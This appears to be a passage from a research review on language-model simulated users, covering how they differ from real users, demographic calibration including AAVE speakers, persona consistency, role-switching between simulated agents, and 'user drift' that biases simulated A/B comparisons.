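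The partners' own messages differed more. On a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), Leslie's averaged 0.71 and the human participants' averaged 0.26. The scoring program relies on emotional words, so a short, flat reply scores close to zero, and some of the gap may reflect message length.

Two experts also read the 50 conversations. When people were clearly reluctant to buy an electric car, Jamie was "politely pushy" and never tried an indirect route such as leasing. Jamie had assumed that people had no money problems, and it showed little empathy when some said the cars were too expensive. The experts reported these problems only in the conversations with people, although many of the Leslies' prompts must have included low incomes. Stating an income in the prompt apparently does not make a simulated partner bring up money the way a person with that income would.

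### Longer, friendlier and more forthcoming

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, measured such differences in a much larger set of conversations. Their framework, realsim, starts from 1,000 real conversations in which someone took at least four turns to complete one task with a chatbot, such as planning a trip or writing a job application. A model summarises each task in a sentence, and a simulated user attempts the same task with a chatbot. The researchers compare the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: length, what users ask for, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, language complexity, personal information, knowledge of the subject and errors.

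They tested seven simulators. One was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The other six were three ordinary models, each tested with two personas. The generic persona was "a human user", and the informed persona was someone suited to the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". The table gives total variation distances from the real users, in percent.

| | Words per conversation | User messages | Distance: personal information | Distance: feedback |
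|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 7.0 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 7.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 6.3 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 4.3 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 5.2 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

With the informed persona, GPT-5.2 wrote about 300 words per message, compared with 21 for real users, even though its prompt said that people are lazy about typing and tend not to give all their information at the start. In all three models, the informed persona made simulated users wordier and made the personal information they revealed less like what real users reveal. Simulated users tended to volunteer their relationships, past activities and plans. They also praised the chatbot much more often than real users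 did, so a developer would learn little about how it handles complaints.

A model wrote these personas from the task scenarios, not from a census, using fewer than ten words for each. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users had 24 attributes. Fang and colleagues told some of their Leslies to introduce themselves. Even without that instruction, a model given a longer list of attributes has more to mention and might mention too much, but realsim has not tested this.

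Some human habits were easier to imitate. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona made language errors at almost the same rate as real users (9.9 against 9.2), and with the informed persona it matched their emotions slightly better than UserLM did. UserLM also had two advantages. Some of the 1,000 conversations came from the collection that supplied its training data, and a program partly enforced its brevity by rejecting any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25.

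In customer service, simulated users' politeness makes chatbots look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a standard test in which a chatbot serves an airline's or online shop's customers, who are normally played by a language model. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A person might call a fee ridiculous and demand that the chatbot waive it, whereas simulated customers often politely tried another approach. The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest one.

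Simulated users also rated the chatbot more favorably than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, its willingness to use the chatbot again was 0.83 points higher on a short rating scale. A simulation could therefore plausibly produce the agreeable personas in the hypothetical town, most of whom would use the council's chatbot again. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also only playing customers, and someone whose own money is at stake may be even less patient.

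Zhou and colleagues tried describing these differences in the prompt and asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, some features became more human, but the model's overall realism score, which also covers the chatbot's success rate and the ratings, fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and one set of human participants compared with another scored 92.7. The researchers call this a small initial experiment, and a better prompt might work. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators outside customer service too, in coding and writing tasks.

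### One simulated user for everybody

All these comparisons treat real users as one population, but a census-based simulation must also represent the groups within that population accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated user represents some groups better than others.

Seshadri and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard or finding a cheaper lamp, five times with GPT-4o as both chatbot and customer to measure difficulty. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried four tasks each with the same chatbot. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, except in Nigeria, where they found participants through personal contacts. Most groups had about 40 people.

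The American participants were White people who mostly used Standard American English and Black people who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE is a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "she be working" means that she usually works. Seshadri and colleagues compared each group with the simulated user by calculating a calibration error,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|,$$

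where $s_i$ is the chatbot's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human attempts at that level. If the simulation predicts 60% at some level and people achieve 39%, that level contributes 21 points times its weight.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
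| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The simulated user's average success rate was exactly 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is within a point of the average for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points above the average for speakers of AAVE. A developer who tested only on the simulated user would have a fair idea of how well the chatbot serves Standard American English speakers on average but overestimate how well it serves AAVE speakers.

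Some of the calibration error is probably noise. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true rate above zero. People completed 31% of the American attempts at that level. This noise does not explain the gap in success between the two groups, which attempted tasks from the same set.

Dialect may not explain the whole gap either, since the groups also differed in race. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With AAVE speakers, the chatbot more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version (39% of conversations, against 25% for the other group). The two groups' messages were almost the same length (about 12.5 words on average) and about equally polite, so these simple measures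 don't capture whatever caused the errors.

The simulated user in this comparison had no assigned demographics, and Seshadri and colleagues had also replaced the customers' names with codes. Their main results therefore show that one default user matches some groups better than others, but not whether giving it a persona would fix this.

### Personas with a country, a dialect or a style

In an appendix, Seshadri and colleagues tested a small persona consisting of a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. It reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed it for Nigerians (0.5 points worse) and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. They also told the original simulated user, which had no persona, to use "please" and "thank you" sparingly. That reduced the error by 6.2 points for Indians, 4.2 for Kenyans and 4.9 for AAVE speakers, but increased it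 slightly for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Across the three nationalities, the instruction about manners therefore did at least as well overall as the persona. These differences are not very reliable, because the instruction moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another difficulty level.

They did not test an AAVE-speaking persona. Such a persona could be realistic only if the model used the dialect about as often as its speakers do, and recent evidence suggests that models use it too little. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman (2026) had versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini write the next turn for each of 100 six-turn excerpts from recorded conversations between African Americans. All of them used fewer features of the dialect than the human speakers did, and their continuations were rather uniform. Gemini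 did worst on both counts when it reasoned before answering. The prompts contained real examples of the dialect, a much stronger cue than "Ethnicity: Black". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models underused the dialect's grammar, and that they kept stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports more favourable evidence. Black Americans judged model-written passages in the dialect to be about as authentic as human-written ones, and sometimes more so. This is compatible with the less favourable results, because a single passage can sound right even if the dialect's features appear too rarely across a thousand passages. Using more dialect also does not always make a persona more realistic. Many people who speak AAVE with friends write to a shop in standard English, so a persona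 that used AAVE in every message would be a caricature. A realistic simulation would need to match how often people in the group use the dialect with a chatbot, which none of these studies measured.

Another option is to specify how a person writes instead of who the person is. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) created two versions of eight types of customer, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. The first version described the character in the usual way. The second set the frequency of questions, hedging, politeness, filler words and other features to none, low, medium or high, and added rules against sounding like an assistant. Konnelly and colleagues then measured whether two conversations by the same persona were more similar in spelling and word patterns than two by different personas. With the usual descriptions, the personas were nearly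 indistinguishable by this measure. The second version made them more distinct in most of the models, but had little effect in two Gemini models.

Konnelly and colleagues stress that distinct voices are not necessarily natural. A linguist chose the frequencies by hand, and nobody compared the results with real customers. But researchers can measure frequencies in a real group's messages and put them in a prompt, whereas "anxious" does not specify how a person writes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) comes closer to this approach by giving simulators profiles of users' grammar mistakes, capitalisation and sentence fragments, and comparing the simulators' messages with real ones.

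### Training on what users write

Most simulated partners run on models trained to be helpful, thorough and clear, unlike many real users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a marker ending the conversation after the chatbot's last reply.

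Training a model to play the user worked best when the researchers started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. On a separate set of real conversations, the resulting model, UserLM, scored 64 out of 100 for predicting when users ended the conversation, while GPT-4o prompted to play a user scored 1. A program for detecting AI-written text gave UserLM's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for real users' messages.

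Naous and colleagues then had each simulator ask GPT-4o for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic. That is plausible, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment shows only that UserLM was harder to help. UserLM also added requirements of its own, such as a particular name for a function, far more often than GPT-4o did (44% against 1%). Real users do this too, but if UserLM does it more than they do, 57.4% is too low.

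UserLM's realism depends on the conversation. It was generally closest to real users in realsim, where the tasks resembled its training data. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, it scored 62.0 for realism, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the chatbot's low success with UserLM to UserLM's difficulty following complex instructions.

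UserLM also does not represent particular groups. Naous and colleagues trained it to write like users in general and left versions for specific demographics or dialects to future work. Training those versions would require many conversations from each group, with the users' attributes recorded. Starting from a general user model might reduce the number needed, but it could not replace the information in a small group's missing conversations.

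Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that researchers should use base models directly. Kang attributes much of the reported failure of simulation to telling an assistant to act as a user, since a base model has learned from millions of writers and retains more of their variety. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the same case. To make the model write as a particular person, Kang uses life stories matched to real people's demographics, following Moon and colleagues. Kang's approach is therefore the most direct way to combine a census-based sample with a voice less like an assistant's. Base models can wander off the subject, so Kang also proposes a "tandem" in which a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model picks one. This step could make the simulated person sound more like an assistant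 again if the assistant model tends to pick the most polished message.

Kang reports that base models predict human messages better than assistants do. Naous and colleagues found the opposite in both pairs of models they compared before further training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the real messages a higher probability. When the larger pair was given the user's goal, perplexity was 40.9 for the base version of Llama 3 and 36.3 for the assistant version, compared with 7.4 for UserLM. The two studies used different conversations and prompts, so both results may be right, but base models evidently don't simulate people well under all conditions.

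### Matching a whole set of conversations

A set of simulated conversations may contain too many patient users and too few who type four words and leave, even if each conversation could pass for a real one. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GroupPersona, a method that copies the mix of behaviour from a set of reference conversations.

A model labels each reference conversation on 12 aspects of the user's behaviour, including politeness, persistence and reaction to errors. Some labels can be predicted from others. For example, users who give commands and only want a task done usually write briefly. The method removes these predictable labels and groups conversations whose remaining labels are similar, which produced 73 to 104 groups in each of four reference sets. It then picks groups in proportion to their size and tells each simulated user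 to behave like a member of the group picked. If 8% of reference users give brief commands and persist after errors, about 8% of simulated users should receive that description.

Liu, Khaziev and colleagues compared the share of each kind of behaviour in simulated and reference conversations using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Averaged over the 12 aspects, the divergence was 0.234 for the best earlier method and 0.177 for GroupPersona. Two samples from the same reference set differed by 0.026, so GroupPersona closed about a quarter of the gap between the best earlier method and that level. Assigning the conversations to groups at random gave 0.245, which suggests that the gain came from how GroupPersona forms its groups.

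The earlier methods did not have access to the reference set's statistics, so a smaller gap was to be expected. The measure also checks only marginal distributions, so it could miss a set with too many users who are both polite and persistent. The reference conversations came from older dialogue collections and Reddit discussions rather than logs of people using a modern chatbot, and a model had rewritten some of the conversations.

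A model rated the reference conversations 6.9 out of 10 for quality. It rated GroupPersona's simulated conversations 7.5 and those from several earlier methods above 8. A researcher who picked the simulator with the highest quality score would therefore have picked one of the less realistic ones.

GroupPersona defines its groups by behaviour, so they contain no information about age, income or ethnicity. To use the method with census-based personas, a researcher would need conversations with people in each demographic group, such as older renters, to learn how common each kind of behaviour is among them.

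## Whether a simulated person stays the same person

A simulated person can change during a conversation or from one conversation to the next, because the model writes each message from only the system prompt and the conversation so far. For example, a person described in the prompt as a retired nurse of 70 may mention tomorrow's shift at the hospital, which contradicts the prompt. She may take over the chatbot's role by recommending electric cars to it when it is trying to sell her one. She may also be a keen environmentalist whenever she talks to one chatbot and indifferent to the environment whenever she talks to another, although the prompt contains nothing about the subject.

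A careful reader can spot a contradiction or a swapped role in a transcript. The change in the nurse's environmentalism can ruin an experiment and is much harder to notice. Each conversation makes sense by itself, so the change appears only when somebody compares many of them.

### Leslie greets Leslie

Fang and colleagues print a conversation about solar panels in which Leslie contradicts its prompt and takes over Jamie's part. Jamie had introduced itself as a woman earning $15,000 to $24,000 a year. The first seven messages went well, but then Leslie introduced itself again. Jamie replied "Hi Leslie!" and said its budget was too tight for solar panels for now. Leslie repeated this message word for word, calling Jamie "Leslie" and claiming Jamie's money problems as its own. Leslie's prompt had forbidden both swapping roles and repeating messages.

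The two experts who compared Jamie's conversations with Leslie to those with people noted only one outright switch of roles, in which Jamie spoke as a study participant who could not afford a car. None of the automated checks had caught it. The experts read only 25 of the simulated conversations, so the true rate of such switches could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%.

### Contradictions under questioning

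In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) built an automated interrogator that looks for contradictions. They took the idea from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who exposed false identities by asking connected questions, checking the answers against outside facts and making people repeat their stories. The interrogator, made up of several language models, asks ten questions about topics such as age, work and family, then 40 more that build on the persona's earlier answers. It also searches the web for the schools, employers and places the persona mentions, and it repeats the first ten questions at the end.

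Some contradictions appear only after several answers. One persona gave its spouse's name as written on their marriage certificate, later said that this person had died in 2004, and finally dated the marriage to 2018. It takes all three answers to show that the story is impossible.

Kim and colleagues questioned 63 real people and ten personas from each of eight sources. The score for internal consistency is the harmonic mean of the share of answers that engaged with the question and the share that contradicted nothing said earlier. This mean is low if either share is low, so a persona cannot get a high score by refusing to answer. The table shows the results for people and three of the eight sources.

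| | Engaged with the question | No contradiction | Internal consistency (0 to 1) | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 94% | 0.90 | 94% |
| Nemotron | 71% | 97% | 0.81 | 93% |
| Character.ai | 81% | 75% | 0.77 | 46% |
| Consistent LLM | 20% | 96% | 0.31 | 14% |

The census-based Nemotron personas contradicted themselves slightly less often than people did, but they lost points because they dodged more questions. Gemini 3 Flash played them, so contradictions no longer seem to be the main problem when a fairly recent model has a detailed profile. The personas from Character.ai, a companion chatbot service, did much worse, and some changed even basic facts such as their year of birth.

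The comparison with people is only rough. Kim and colleagues recruited the 63 people through acquaintances, and most were in their twenties to forties, with many from South Korea. The interrogator also never sees the persona's description, so a simulated 70-year-old who always claimed to be 40 would pass.

Kim and colleagues also asked the ten opening questions again in a new conversation, where the persona had no access to its earlier answers. The Nemotron personas gave matching answers 84% of the time. Some of the mismatches may concern details that the profile left open. For example, if a profile doesn't mention children, the persona could have two in one conversation and none in the next without contradicting itself within either conversation.

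### Training a persona to be consistent

The model behind the Consistent LLM personas was trained specifically to avoid inconsistency. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues wanted to fix simulated patients who recovered from depression after a few kind words, and simulated students whom a teacher could easily talk into a different learning style (*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They had a language model judge whether each message fitted the persona's description, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to write messages that the judge approved. Consistency with the description rose by between 21% and 59%, depending on the type of conversation.

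Under Kim and colleagues' questioning, the trained personas still rarely contradicted themselves, but four-fifths of their answers were evasive or irrelevant. The training may have contributed to this, since a message that says little is hard to contradict. However, this is not a fair test of the method, because the model was small, its training covered only three types of conversation, and five of the other seven sources ran on the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash.

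Rewarding consistency can also penalise realistic change, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do this when people change their minds. A simulated depressed patient should not recover in three messages, but one who never feels better whatever the counsellor says would be just as misleading. Age and birthplace should stay fixed, while an opinion about electric cars should be able to change in response to an argument that would persuade a real person.

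### Taking over the partner's role

Role-switching can be much more common than the single case in Fang and colleagues' conversations suggests. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between two language models, most of them acting as agents for a customer and a seller with different goals. In one, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel it was supposed to bargain with, and the hotel's agent went along with it. GPT-4o flagged such cases in the transcripts, and its labels matched human reviewers' 91% of the time.

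Depending on the model, one party took on the other's role in 5% to 70% of conversations. With GPT-4o as the customer, this happened in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain negotiations. The switch came at turn 7.6 on average, well before the end of a twelve-turn conversation like Jamie and Leslie's. Customers switched more often than sellers, perhaps because the models' training favoured the business side. This is a bad sign for simulated partners, who usually play the customer. Every conversation that Shekkizhar and colleagues checked had ended in a completed deal, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual measure of success.

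Telling the customer explicitly that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not solve the problem in the models most prone to taking over the other role, and letting models reason first lowered the average rate only from 38% to 33%. Requiring each reply to include a separate statement of the speaker's role reduced the rate to 9% in the models tested. The other party never saw this statement, so researchers can use the method without making the conversation sound stranger. Newer models may need it less, since GPT-5 took over the other role in only 2% to 10% of conversations.

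Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulated user keeps its role when a chatbot invites it to swap. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. The researchers counted supplying an answer as leaving the role, but a real user might also guess, so not every answer is a failure. Models trained on real users' messages kept to the role better than ordinary assistant models did.

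Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside the models. They had a model reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant, and took the difference between its average internal activity in the two roles. This difference gives a direction that corresponds to the user's role. Activity along this direction weakened in long simulations, which fits the late onset of role-switching. Artificially strengthening it made the simulated users terser and more casual. But it also exaggerated the behaviour that their instructions asked for, by 17.9 percentage points on average compared with real users, and it could obscure their individual profiles. In a census-based simulation, it would therefore make a simulated person more convincing as a user, but might also remove the traits that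 distinguish them from other simulated people.

Training can target the problem directly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave their model, UserLM-2.0, no reward for a conversation in which it switched to the assistant's role, copied out its task or repeated itself. The model produced usable conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Usable conversations also had to cover most of the task, end properly and sound natural, so these figures do not measure role-switching alone. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that serious lapses still occur. One simulated customer of an online shop told the shop's chatbot to behave like a Linux terminal, then asked it for a biography of a figure skater.

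### How two chatbots create two populations

None of these remedies would stop the nurse from being an environmentalist with one chatbot and not with another. In each conversation, she stays in her role and contradicts neither her prompt nor herself. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this change user drift and argue that it undermines the most common experiment with simulated people, which compares the results of giving identical personas two different chatbots.

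The experiment looks like a randomised trial. In a trial with people, a coin toss decides which chatbot each person gets. The participants' habits, tastes and histories exist before the toss, so the toss spreads them about evenly between the two groups, and any later difference between the groups must come from the chatbots or from chance. Identical personas seem even better, because each one can try both chatbots.

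But the personas are identical only in what the prompt states. The description "a 30-year-old man" leaves open whether he is an athlete. The model fills in that detail during the conversation, based on everything in it so far, including the chatbot's messages. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one of which discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. In the human writing that the model was trained on, people who have technical conversations about training are often serious athletes, so the model tends to continue such a conversation as an athlete would. The conversation therefore influences whether the simulated man is an athlete, which reverses the order in real life, where being an athlete influences which conversations a man has.

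Lin and colleagues use four letters to describe the problem:

- $L$ is what the prompt states about the person, here that he is 30 and male.
- $A$ is the treatment, here 1 if he talks to chatbot 1 and 0 if he talks to chatbot 2.
- $X$ is the whole person, including everything the prompt leaves out, such as whether he is an athlete.
- $Y$ is the outcome, here his rating of the chatbot.

Suppose that 60% of the simulated "30-year-old men" become athletes when they talk to chatbot 1, the technical one, and 20% do when they talk to chatbot 2. Athletes are hard to please and give either chatbot a rating of 2. Everyone else gives either chatbot a 4.

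| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 60% | 20% |
| Rating by athletes | 2 | 2 |
| Rating by others | 4 | 4 |
| Average rating | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 |

Chatbot 2 seems better by 0.8 points, although neither chatbot is better for anyone. In general, the average rating in the simulation is

$$E[Y\mid A=a,L]=\sum_x E[Y\mid A=a,X=x,L]\;P(X=x\mid A=a,L).$$

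The first factor is how people of type $x$ rate chatbot $a$, and the second is how common that type is among the simulated people who talk to chatbot $a$. In a randomised trial, the second factor would be $P(X=x\mid L)$ for both chatbots. In the simulation, $P(X\mid A=1,L)$ can differ from $P(X\mid A=0,L)$, in which case different mixes of people rate the two chatbots. Lin and colleagues therefore regard the simulation as an observational study, like one that compares the customers of two gyms without asking why they chose their gym.

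Lin and colleagues show that the observed difference is the true effect plus a term for the change in population, which can be positive or negative. If chatbot 1 were better by half a point for everyone, its average would be 3.3, still lower than chatbot 2's. Running more conversations would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. Assigning the chatbots at random would not help, because the people change after the assignment.

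This removes a natural defence of simulation, that a biased simulator can still make fair comparisons. Hullman and colleagues describe a condition, formulated by Perkowski, that the defence requires the simulator's average error to be the same for both chatbots. If the model makes a persona half a point too generous to both, subtracting one rating from the other removes the error. But suppose that 30% of real 30-year-old men were athletes. The true average in the example would then be 3.4 for either chatbot, so the simulation is 0.6 points too low for chatbot 1 and 0.2 points too high for chatbot 2. Rerunning the same personas after each product change, as MatrAIx allows, relies on Perkowski's condition.

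Realistic answers do not show that the condition holds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured how human the data from simulated individuals looked and how accurately the same individuals reproduced treatment effects, and found that the two diverged systematically. The estimates were better for treatments that appealed to group norms, which people often write about, than for treatments in which participants had to imagine a situation for themselves.

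### Asking about traits that a chatbot cannot change

A researcher cannot observe everything a model has assumed about a simulated man, but can ask him. Lin and colleagues borrow the negative control from epidemiology. A negative control is something the treatment cannot affect, so if it differs between the groups, something else about them must differ too. For example, a health coach cannot change a man's race or whether he competed in a sport at school. If 60% of the men who talked to chatbot 1 say they competed and 20% of those who talked to chatbot 2 do, the two groups differ in more than which chatbot they talked to.

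Lin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the measure that Song and Hong used to compare personas with the population. If $Z$ is the answer to the control question, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \bigl|P(Z=z\mid A=1,L)-P(Z=z\mid A=0,L)\bigr|.$$

For the school athletes, it is half of 40% plus 40%, or 40%.

The answer to a good control question must be unaffected by the treatment in real people and related to the unstated traits that matter. The treatment does not affect eye colour, but asking about it would not reveal a surplus of athletes. Asking how much the man enjoys exercise would reveal the surplus, but a good health coach might change how much he enjoys it.

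The distance also never falls to zero in practice, as Lin and colleagues point out, because two small samples differ by chance. If a trait divides people evenly and each chatbot has 30 conversations with a persona, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 10%. With five conversations each, it would be about 25%.

### Writing the missing traits into the persona

Settling the unstated traits before the conversation starts would remove the false difference. In the example, a researcher would let each man talk to both chatbots many times and ask after each conversation whether he was an athlete. The researcher would then pool the answers from both chatbots, pick one at random, add it to that man's description and restart both conversations. Since 60% of the answers from one chatbot and 20% from the other are "athlete", 40% of the men would become athletes with either chatbot. Both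 averages would then be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

Lin and colleagues repeat this with two new questions at a time and check the negative controls after every round. They stop when the distance is small enough, or after a set number of rounds. They don't add everything at once because long descriptions take more computation, can lead to errors in the model's answers and may narrow the population. They also ask the outcome question, the control questions and the questions about missing traits in separate copies of the conversation, so that no answer influences another.

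The researchers tested the method on six model versions from the Qwen, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Gemini families. For most models, they used 100 personas with 30 trials each, and every trial covered both conditions. For Gemini 3 Flash, they could afford only 10 personas with 5 trials each. Each persona began with just an age and a sex or gender, taken from real people in existing datasets.

| Setting | Treatment | Outcome |
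|---|---|---|
| Survey | A statement in favour of making border security a top concern, or one in favour of making enforcement a lower priority than reform | Whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority |
| Books | A chatbot that discusses a book in a positively or negatively biased way | How likely the person is to read it |
| Films | The same for a film | How likely the person is to watch it |

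In all three settings, the negative controls included race, citizenship, political party and ideology. The survey's controls also included five other political questions, and those for the conversations about books and films included whether the person had already heard of the title. Lin and colleagues first added region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance to the personas, then answers to 20 questions about the topic, which a language model had written. The questions for the survey included how often the person worried about crime in the neighbourhood, and those for books included how many the person read in a year.

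Before any additions, the negative controls usually differed substantially between the two conditions. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased this distance in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Adding religion and religious attendance tended to reduce it, and the questions about the topic usually reduced it further before it levelled off. For books and films, the distance fell clearly for many models but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS. The measured treatment effect also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting it.

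The initial increase matters a great deal for census-based personas, because official statistics provide region, income, education and marital status. Lin and colleagues compare it to a known statistical problem, in which adjusting for only some of the relevant differences between two groups can make a comparison worse. They still recommend stating these attributes, since a researcher needs them to represent a population, but they also recommend adding traits related to the task. For Fang and colleagues' topic, these might include whether Leslie has somewhere to charge a car and how far Leslie drives each day.

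### How far the correction can be trusted

Lin and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all bias. Some relevant traits will always be missing from the description, and writing a trait into a prompt only approximates statistical conditioning. A steady estimate may mean only that more questions of the same kind would not correct it further. They also did not run the experiments on people, so nobody knows whether the adjusted effects are closer to the human ones.

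The negative controls have weaknesses too. Race and citizenship are safe controls, but the survey also used the priority a person gives to terrorism, which might rise in a real person who has just read about "national security". For books, the demographic controls sometimes barely moved while the measured effect kept changing, so the controls evidently missed some of the drift. GPT-OSS often refused to answer, which can also hide drift.

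Part of the improvement could be an artefact, because the distance could fall somewhat from round to round without any reduction in drift. As the description grows, a persona's answers become more predictable, and predictable answers differ less by chance. If a persona gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time in both conditions, 30 conversations in each condition produce a distance of only about 4% by chance, compared with 10% if its answers are evenly split.

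The method also makes the two groups more alike without making them more like the public. In the example, 40% of the men became athletes because that was the average of two numbers the model had made up. Lin and colleagues found that in one model the overall mix of some traits shifted over the rounds. A researcher who starts from microdata can copy more attributes from the same respondent, but not the number of books they read, because the Census Bureau does not ask about it.

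Better models may not solve the problem and could make it worse. After the conversations about books, Lin and colleagues asked the personas to repeat the attributes in their descriptions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B remembered the least, and they were also the two models that drifted very little in the film setting. Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. The evidence comes from only a few models, but it suggests that remembering the assigned attributes does not protect against drift in the others.

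Another approach is to tell the model about the experiment. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found signs of the same problem in simulated economic experiments. A model that sees a high price, for example, may infer that competitors charge more too. They propose stating in the prompt what the experimenter varies and the range of values each participant could be given, so that the model doesn't infer other differences from the value it sees. Experimenters usually hide this information from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the experimenter wants, and a model might do the same. Spelling out the background instead has its own drawback, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). If the prompt states the competitors' prices, the simulated customer may give them far more weight than a real one would.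 Similarly, a Leslie whose description mentions a charging point might bring it up in every conversation.

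## When a simulated person states or hides its demographics

A researcher also has to decide how much a simulated person should tell its partner about itself. Suppose Leslie's prompt gives it an income of $15,000 to $24,999 a year. Four things can happen to this attribute in a conversation:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated truthfully | Leslie gives the assigned value | "I make about $20,000 a year." |
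| Withheld | Leslie writes nothing that gives the value or hints at it | "What colours does it come in?" |
| Leaked | Leslie does not give the value, but the partner can infer it | "I get most of my groceries from the food bank." |
| Misstated | Leslie gives a different value | "I make about $90,000 a year." |

"Truthfully" means only that the statement matches the prompt, since Leslie has no income outside it. The outcome can change during a conversation, for example if Leslie withholds her income for five messages and leaks it in the sixth. It also depends on the reader, because a strong model may infer an income from details that a weaker one overlooks.

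Sorting real transcripts this way can be difficult. Fang and colleagues print a message in which Leslie supports workers' rights and complains that electric cars are too expensive for "working-class people like me". This suggests a low income and left-wing politics without naming an income bracket or a party. But they print the message without Leslie's assigned attributes, so readers cannot check whether the suggestion is correct. In another message, Jamie addresses Leslie as a small business owner, although the prompts did not assign occupations. GPT-4 apparently invented the business, so none of the four outcomes applies.

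### All or nothing

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each Leslie either to begin with a self-introduction that included all its demographic information or to hide everything except its name. They told every Leslie to pretend to be human.

Jamie received similar instructions, but they depended on whether Jamie admitted to being a chatbot:

| Jamie's condition | Admits to being a chatbot | States its demographics |
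|---|---|---|
| Declared chatbot | Yes | No |
| Posing as human, open | No | Yes |
| Posing as human, private | No | No |

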